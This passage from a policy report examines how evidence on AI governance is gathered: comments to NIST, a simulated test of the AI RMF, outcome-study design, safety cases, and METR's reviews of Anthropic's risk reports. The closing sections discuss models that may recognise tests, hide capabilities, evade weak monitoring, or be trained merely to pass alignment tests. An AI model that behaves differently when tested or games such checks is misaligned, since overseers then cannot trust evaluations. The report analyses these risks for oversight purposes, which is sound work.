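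In their published comments on the benchmark draft, the Princeton researchers supported their requests with measurements, while the civil rights groups described NFHA's housing test without giving figures. NFHA wants evaluators in fields such as housing and lending to check whether a model treats people differently because of a protected characteristic, and whether its results disadvantage a protected group. It also wants them to record whether the chosen benchmark could detect either problem.

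Through practical experience, NFHA identified a problem that a literature review might miss. Its test used a second language model to score the answers, and the test breaks if the supplier withdraws that model, which can happen at any time. The groups therefore want organisations to document a plan for replacing the scoring model. The request is sensible, and an engineer can confirm the problem without a large study.

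Nobody can yet compare the draft with a final version to see which comments NIST accepted. Even with a final version, it would be hard to tell why NIST rejected a particular comment. If it left out the civil rights groups' proposals, for example, the reason might be political rather than a lack of evidence, given the White House's instructions for revising the AI RMF.

Draft guidance can change after comments. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST incorporated feedback from more than 70 experts into the second draft of its guidelines on misuse. NIST added material for developers of open models and for other companies in the supply chain, along with appendices on chemical, biological and cyber misuse. The AI Alliance, a coalition that supports open AI development, says NIST adopted many of its recommendations. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) also welcomes several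 changes that match the group's earlier feedback. Both groups have an interest in appearing influential, and NIST may have planned some of the changes anyway.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Love of 854 binding federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to build a record that will stand up in court. NIST's guidance is voluntary, so the same figure may not apply to it.

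Tran and colleagues also studied who comments on AI and what they cite. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information, and kept 2,664 after removing short submissions, duplicates and unreadable files. Businesses were the largest group, with 709 comments. Their comments contained fewer than half as many citations as comments of the same length from universities or civil society groups. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

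These results count against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical papers. However, citation counts do not measure quality, and a company may offer valuable evidence by describing its own unpublished tests without citing anything. Tran and colleagues found that 42% of the citations to research were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, and that 38 organisations, about 5% of those in that part of the analysis, made 55% of all self-citations. These organisations included companies, universities and civil society groups.

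An agency also has to consider what the commenters sell. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Twilio and Cloudflare among the organisations that told NIST that AI agents need digital identities that others can verify. Okta mainly sells identity software, so it probably knows the subject better than most commenters, but it would also profit from the recommendation. NIST can't treat agreement among such companies as independent confirmation, because their shared commercial interest could explain it.

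### A stress test with simulated staff

Guidance can rest on good evidence and still be unusable by the staff who have to follow it. Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, looked for such problems in the AI RMF by having a language model play employees of a lender. They varied three things:

- **Role:** a top executive of the whole company, an executive in charge of a business line, a middle manager, or the person responsible for the system.
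- **System:** a conventional machine learning model that scores loan risk, or a "copilot" built on a large language model that assists the staff who assess loans.
- **Hard case:** a borderline refusal with a weak justification, an apparent disparity affecting a protected group, or staff who have drifted from the intended procedure and rely too much on the system.

This gives 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 combinations. For each one, the researchers gave GPT-5.5 the AI RMF and had it respond five times in the assigned role, for a total of 120 responses. A language model then scored each response separately against a fixed rubric.

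The rubric covered three main outcomes. A response had governance value if the work it described would help the whole organisation see a problem, decide what to do or correct it. Writing a policy or building a dashboard was not enough. Structural fit meant the framework suited the system as people actually used it, including their habits and supervision. For risk reduction, the response also had to describe a concrete way the work would make harm less likely or less severe.

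All 120 responses received full marks for understanding the role, turning the framework into tasks for that role, and identifying who was responsible for what. The results for the three main outcomes were lower. Each row of the table covers 20 responses:

| System and hard case | Full structural fit | Governance value | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring model, weak justification | 20 | 8 | 6 |
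| Scoring model, apparent disparity | 20 | 13 | 8 |
| Scoring model, drift and over-reliance | 20 | 6 | 3 |
| Copilot, weak justification | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Copilot, apparent disparity | 8 | 15 | 4 |
| Copilot, drift and over-reliance | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| All 120 responses | 93 | 57 | 22 |

Whether a response had governance value depended heavily on the role. All 30 responses from the top executive did, compared with 18 from the business-line executive, 6 from the middle manager and 3 from the person responsible for the system. Simons and Broniatowski attribute this to differences in authority. The people closest to the system may notice a problem first, but they often can't order anyone to stop using it.

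The type of system made little difference to governance value but a large difference to risk reduction. Seventeen responses achieved risk reduction for the scoring model, and only 5 did for the copilot. A scoring model has thresholds and error rates that a company can adjust. Much of the copilot's risk comes from how staff interpret its suggestions and how much they trust them. In 19 responses about the copilot, the work had governance value but the framework did not fully fit the system. None of those 19 achieved risk reduction, compared with 5 of the 11 where the framework fit fully.

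Some of these results follow from the rubric. A response could not score well on governance value unless it connected the work to someone with authority, so executives had an advantage. The rubric also treated risk reduction as a step after governance value, which helps explain why no response achieved risk reduction without governance value. The link between structural fit and risk reduction is more informative, because the rubric did not require it.

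Simons and Broniatowski did not set out to predict how real employees would behave. Their simulated staff all knew who was in charge of what, an assumption the researchers consider optimistic. The simulated staff also had no bonus to protect, no backlog of loans and no manager who dislikes bad news. Real staff might do worse for these reasons, or better because they can phone a colleague in the legal department.

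All 120 responses came from GPT-5.5, and the researchers did not have people check the scores. The statistical tests therefore describe how GPT-5.5 responds to these prompts, and cannot be used to estimate how many lenders would succeed. No one made a loan or changed a real procedure, so "risk reduction" means that the scoring model rated a proposal as plausible.

Every response used the AI RMF, so the experiment can't show whether the framework helped. Showing that would require a second version in which GPT-5.5 is told only to manage the risk. If it did equally well, the framework would have added nothing in the simulation. An agency could test a draft with both versions, revise the items that the simulated middle managers could not connect to anyone with authority, and then try the revised text on real employees.

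## Checking whether following the guidance reduces harm

Simons and Broniatowski used simulated staff. To find out whether the AI RMF prevents wrongful refusals, researchers have to study real organisations. They have to establish separately whether those organisations use the framework (adoption), whether they do what it describes (conformity), and whether fewer people are harmed as a result (outcome).

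Much of a framework's benefit can disappear between these steps. Suppose 60% of lenders adopt a framework, half of those carry it out properly, and doing so prevents 30% of wrongful refusals. If all lenders are the same size and the others gain nothing, wrongful refusals across the industry fall by

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 9%

A survey could truthfully report 60% adoption, and its readers would have no idea that the benefit was 9%.

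NIST's *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (2026) proposes a way to study the effects of AI standards, so it can't show whether any particular standard has worked.

### Adoption and conformity

Dhiman describes the AI RMF as widely adopted. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, call it the focal point for industry, government and policymakers. Both descriptions are plausible, but neither says how many organizations use the framework. NIST keeps no register of users because the framework is voluntary. "Using" it could also mean applying three of its 72 subcategories or all of them.

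Companies that sell compliance software sometimes publish adoption percentages without stating whom they asked or how many replied. Such figures are useless as evidence. If a company surveys 1,000 firms, 100 reply, and 60 of those use the AI RMF, it can report 60% adoption. The true share among the 1,000 could be anywhere from 6% to 96%, depending on how many of the other 900 use it. A national statistics office could produce much better figures by asking a random sample of businesses whether they use the framework and which items they apply.

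NIST sets no pass marks for the AI RMF and lets organisations choose among its items, so two competent auditors could disagree about whether a lender follows it. Auditors can more easily check conformity with a management standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, but Kroll and colleagues note that how to ensure such standards work well in practice is still an open research question.

The best evidence on compliance comes from rules that require organizations to publish a document. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. Student investigators for *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to job applicants, which the city also requires.

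The missing audits may not mean that disobedience is widespread. The city's rules leave employers a good deal of room to decide whether their software counts as an automated hiring tool. An employer with no audit on its website may be breaking the law or may have concluded that the law doesn't apply, and an outsider can't tell which. A regulator who wants to measure compliance therefore needs a list of the organisations that a rule covers, as well as the documents they publish.

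### Whether documentation makes systems safer

Evidence on outcomes is even scarcer. Kroll and colleagues studied disasters such as Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes for lessons about AI. Researchers have proposed many competing formats for AI documentation, such as standard descriptions of a data set's origins or a model's limits. Kroll and colleagues report that little research has examined whether any of these formats improves information about risk, or its communication, in ways that make systems safer.

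Several items in the AI RMF require only an evaluation and a record of the result. A record prevents harm only if somebody reads it and changes a decision. Kroll and colleagues give the example of Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk department ran a stress test and recorded that rising interest rates would endanger the bank's bonds. The department then changed the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

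Kroll and colleagues warn that large amounts of irrelevant and incorrect documentation may be worse than none, since it can hide the important facts and give managers the impression that someone has dealt with the risk. They call the worst cases "expensive but meaningless rituals", a phrase from the accounting scholar Michael Power.

They describe one practice in the software industry that seems to avoid this. Site reliability engineers, who keep large internet services running, agree on an "error budget" with management in advance. A service that promises to be available 99.9% of the time may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up those minutes, the company postpones launching new features. Executives can usually overrule this, but the process is deliberately burdensome and includes a written review afterwards. The lender could similarly agree beforehand to suspend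 its assistant if wrongful refusals exceed one in 1,000 applications.

An error budget suits failures that cost the company money, such as outages. When a lender wrongly refuses an applicant, the applicant bears most of the harm, so the lender has less reason to keep to its error budget. Kroll and colleagues think that in such cases the incentive has to come from outside pressure, such as regulation.

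They based their conclusion about the lack of research on an expert review of the field, without systematically counting studies. Their case studies are famous accidents, and ignored warnings are easy to find after an accident. This selection also leaves out the many organisations with rushed staff and bad paperwork that have never had a disaster. The case studies can therefore suggest how documentation fails, but can't show how often it does.

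### What an outcome study needs

A study of outcomes needs a definition of harm that investigators can apply consistently to every system, such as a loan refusal that an independent reviewer overturns. It also needs a comparison group. Lenders that choose to follow a framework are probably more careful than those that don't, so they might have fewer incidents even if the framework were useless. Random assignment solves this problem. For example, an authority could draw lots among lenders that want help with the framework, then help half of them this year and the rest next year.

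The study also has to be large enough. Suppose 2% of systems have a serious incident each year, and researchers want to detect a fall to 1%. They accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance (the study's power) of detecting the fall if it is real. The number of systems they need in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

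Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two incident rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. With 0.02 and 0.01,

*n* = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

or 4,600 systems in total, followed for a year. Modest complications raise the number quickly:

| Situation | Incident rates the study would compare | Systems needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the framework group follows it, and investigators find every incident | 2% and 1% | 2,300 |
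| Investigators find only half of the incidents | 1% and 0.5% | 4,700 |
| Half of the framework group ignores the framework | 2% and 1.5% | 10,800 |
| The harm is ten times rarer | 0.2% and 0.1% | 23,500 |

The formula treats systems as independent, but many of them are not. If 20 lenders build on the same supplier's model, one bad update may cause incidents at all of them. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of systems that share a model and ρ measures how strongly their incidents are correlated. With *m* = 20 and ρ = 0.1, the required sample rises from 2,300 systems to about 6,700.

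Comparing reported incidents can be misleading, even with a large sample, if the framework changes how many incidents people notice. The AI RMF encourages monitoring, so lenders that follow it should find more of their own mistakes. Suppose they have incidents in 1% of systems and notice 80% of them, while other lenders have incidents in 2% and notice 40%. Both groups would report a rate of 0.8%, and the study would show no benefit even though the framework had halved the harm. Investigators can avoid this by checking a random sample of decisions in both groups themselves, but this costs far more than collecting reports.

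A study of common systems, such as loan assistants or hiring tools, could reach these numbers, though it would be expensive. Only a handful of companies make the most advanced models, which is too few for such a study.

### Incidents without a count of systems

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, many of them from the news, cannot replace such a study on its own. Calculating an incident rate also requires the number of AI systems in use, which the database does not provide. If reports double from 100 to 200 a year while the number of systems in use grows from 10,000 to 40,000, the rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, but anyone who looked only at the reports would think that AI had become more dangerous.

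Calculating the rate of harm from AI requires knowing how much AI is used. Nobody has that figure, partly because most organisations don't have to tell anyone that they use AI. Companies that know how many customers use their models often keep the number confidential. It is also unclear whether to count models, products or decisions, since one language model may run inside thousands of products, and a product that makes ten decisions a year has fewer opportunities to cause harm than one that makes a million. Aviation authorities can calculate accident rates because they know how many flights take place.

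The count of reported incidents is flawed too. Journalists write about a car crash more readily than about a wrong credit decision, and reports may rise after a famous scandal only because people are paying more attention.

The EU may come closer to measuring a true incident rate once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems begin. The Act requires providers to register many stand-alone high-risk systems in a database and to report serious incidents to the authorities. However, a registered system could be in use at one bank or at a thousand, so the authorities would also need to know how many decisions each system makes.

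Even complete records of accidents could prove only that a system can fail. As Kroll and colleagues point out, the absence of accidents does not prove that it is safe.

### The surgical checklist

Medical researchers have already tested whether following official guidance reduces harm, and the results changed when the guidance became compulsory. The guidance was the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist, which has 19 items. The surgical team goes through some of them aloud before anaesthesia, some before the first incision and the rest before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, they confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and count the instruments at the end.

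Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, tested a surgical checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries, with 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 after. Ontario later pushed all its hospitals to use a checklist by requiring them to publish how often they used one. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared more than 100,000 operations before the change with a similar number after it, at 101 hospitals.

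| Study | Deaths before | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals, 2009 | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Ontario, 2014 | 0.71% | 0.65% |

The first study found that deaths fell by almost half. In Ontario, the fall was small enough to be due to chance. The estimated odds of death were 0.91 times the earlier odds, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03. This interval excludes a fall close to half but includes a fall of a fifth, which would still save many lives.

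One explanation is that Ontario's hospitals filled in the checklist without changing what they did. They reported using it in nearly every operation, but staff can complete a form even if nobody is listening. In an editorial on the Ontario study, the surgeon and patient safety researcher Lucian Leape argued that a checklist works only if teams actually use it, which takes training and local leadership. The eight hospitals had both, and researchers were watching them. Kroll and colleagues similarly see a checklist as a tool for drawing out and sharing information about risk, and think people in computing too often treat it as a standard to pass.

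Ontario also had a lower death rate before adopting the checklist than the eight hospitals had after adopting it, though the two groups of patients were not alike. In the 2009 study, deaths fell most clearly at the four hospitals in poorer countries, from 2.1% to 1.0%. At the four in richer countries, they fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance. Many of Ontario's teams were probably doing the important checks before they adopted the checklist.

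The 2009 result may also have overstated the checklist's benefit. Each hospital was compared only with its own past, so anything else that improved at the same time would be credited to the checklist, and staff who know researchers are watching tend to take more care. A later trial in Norway addressed part of this problem by introducing the checklist to surgical departments at two hospitals in random order. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) reported that complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% of operations, while the fall in deaths was not statistically significant. The checklist probably helps where teams use it seriously, but a legal duty to report its use does not guarantee that they will.

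A study of the first enthusiastic adopters of an AI framework would probably overstate its benefits for the same reasons. Regulators could learn more by copying the Norwegian design. The EU has postponed its high-risk duties and will introduce them on two dates. If it had chosen at random which kinds of provider went first, researchers could have compared the two groups between those dates. Random selection may be legally or politically impossible for a binding law, but it would be easy for a voluntary programme with limited places.

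### Safety cases for harms too rare to count

Outcome studies cannot show whether following the guidance prevents catastrophes. To detect a fall in yearly incidents from one in 10,000 systems to one in 20,000, researchers would need about 470,000 systems in each group, and they would have to let the incidents happen in order to count them. Engineers in the nuclear, rail and defence industries instead use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

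The lender could write a small one. Its *claim* might be that nobody can use a bank statement to make the assistant reveal another customer's data. The *argument* would be that the assistant can open only one customer's file at a time and cannot send messages. The *evidence* would include the access settings, the software design and the results of attempts to get round both. The claim has to be narrow enough for someone to prove it wrong, so "the assistant is secure" would be too broad.

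A reviewer then looks for ways the claim could be false even if all the evidence is true. For example, the supplier might keep a log of every customer's documents that the model can read. The lender has to rule this out with further evidence, change the design, or weaken the claim. Kroll and colleagues cite the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby on the importance of scepticism throughout, because people who build a system tend to look for evidence in its favour.

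A safety argument can fail when it applies accurate evidence about one system to another. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem in the 737 MAX was safe because it had performed well in a military tanker aircraft. It had performed well there, but it worked differently in the 737 MAX, the pilots did not know about key differences, and a series of fatal accidents followed. A developer makes a similar inference when it argues that a newer model is safe because an older one behaved well.

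Reviewers have no accepted formula for turning a safety case into a probability, although simple arithmetic sets some limits. Suppose a case needs five claims to be true, and the reviewers are 95% confident in each. If the doubts about the claims are independent, their confidence in the whole case should be

0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

The figure is 95% if the claims can fail only together, and 75% if no two can fail together. A case with many necessary claims can therefore be much weaker than any one of them.

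Several lines of evidence support a claim more strongly than one does, but they add much less if they share a weakness, such as the assumption that a model behaves the same way in tests as in normal use.

Some safety engineers prefer not to estimate probabilities. Nancy Leveson's method, called STAMP, maps who or what controls each part of a system and what feedback those controllers receive. Analysts then search the map for paths to a dangerous state and redesign the system to remove them. In the lender's case, they might notice that officers can overrule the assistant but never hear what happened to the applicants they refused. The analysis covers only what the analysts thought to include in the map. Kroll and colleagues recommend research on using STAMP for AI, but they warn that people may assume a system is safe because it passed the analysis.

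*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) divides the possible arguments that an advanced AI system is safe into four kinds. A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that the model can be trusted not to try, or that trustworthy AI advisers consider it safe. The first is the easiest to support with tests, but it fails once models are capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

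### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes close to a safety case. Its section on misalignment makes eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from several other kinds of misalignment. Anthropic supports the claim about unnoticed misalignment with its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the way it trained the current models, and its alignment tests.

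The company also lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. This would directly weaken the evidence from the alignment tests, and probably the record of earlier models too, since part of that record comes from tests. The four lines of support are therefore not fully independent.

METR, the non-profit that measures AI time horizons, reviewed this section of Anthropic's risk report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophic harm, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not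 confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

In the terms of Clymer and colleagues, the reviewers accepted an argument from inability but were unconvinced by the arguments from control and trustworthiness. An argument from inability reassures only until a more capable model arrives, as is also true when a model falls well below a capability threshold. METR's own measurements suggest that more capable models arrive quickly.

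A review of this kind checks whether the evidence supports the conclusion, without testing the model itself. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. If Anthropic had overlooked a dangerous ability or misdescribed an experiment, the reviewers would have had little chance of noticing.

However, examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led the reviewers to think that its monitoring, one of the main safeguards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic checked the review.

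Jurkovic and colleagues had started work under an older arrangement with less access. Five days before their review appeared, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. It did so because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of the information would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic also set out conditions for evaluators, including that they hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially.

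METR published results from this deeper access on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions targeted confidential information that could speed up other developers.

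Greater access thus gave METR better information but let outsiders check less of its reasoning. METR partly offset this by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second group of experts would be most useful for reviewing that evidence.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of auditing is premature, because researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that anyone can cleanly verify. Anthropic's eight claims are a step towards standardised claims, but they don't provide the missing measurement methods. A company may train its model until it passes the alignment tests, and an auditor who confirms that it passed then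 learns little about whether the model is aligned.

Kroll and colleagues say an effective critic needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation, and influence over decisions. METR now has a good deal of access and has had some influence. In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and said it expected the company to revise the public version. METR has less protection, since Anthropic decides how much access evaluators get and what they may publish about its secrets.

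METR's error rate is also unknown. A company could measure it by giving several teams of reviewers the same internal material, with a serious flaw planted in some copies, and counting how many teams found it. If each team independently had a 70% chance of finding the flaw, a single team would miss it 30% of the time, and two teams would both miss it 9% of the time.
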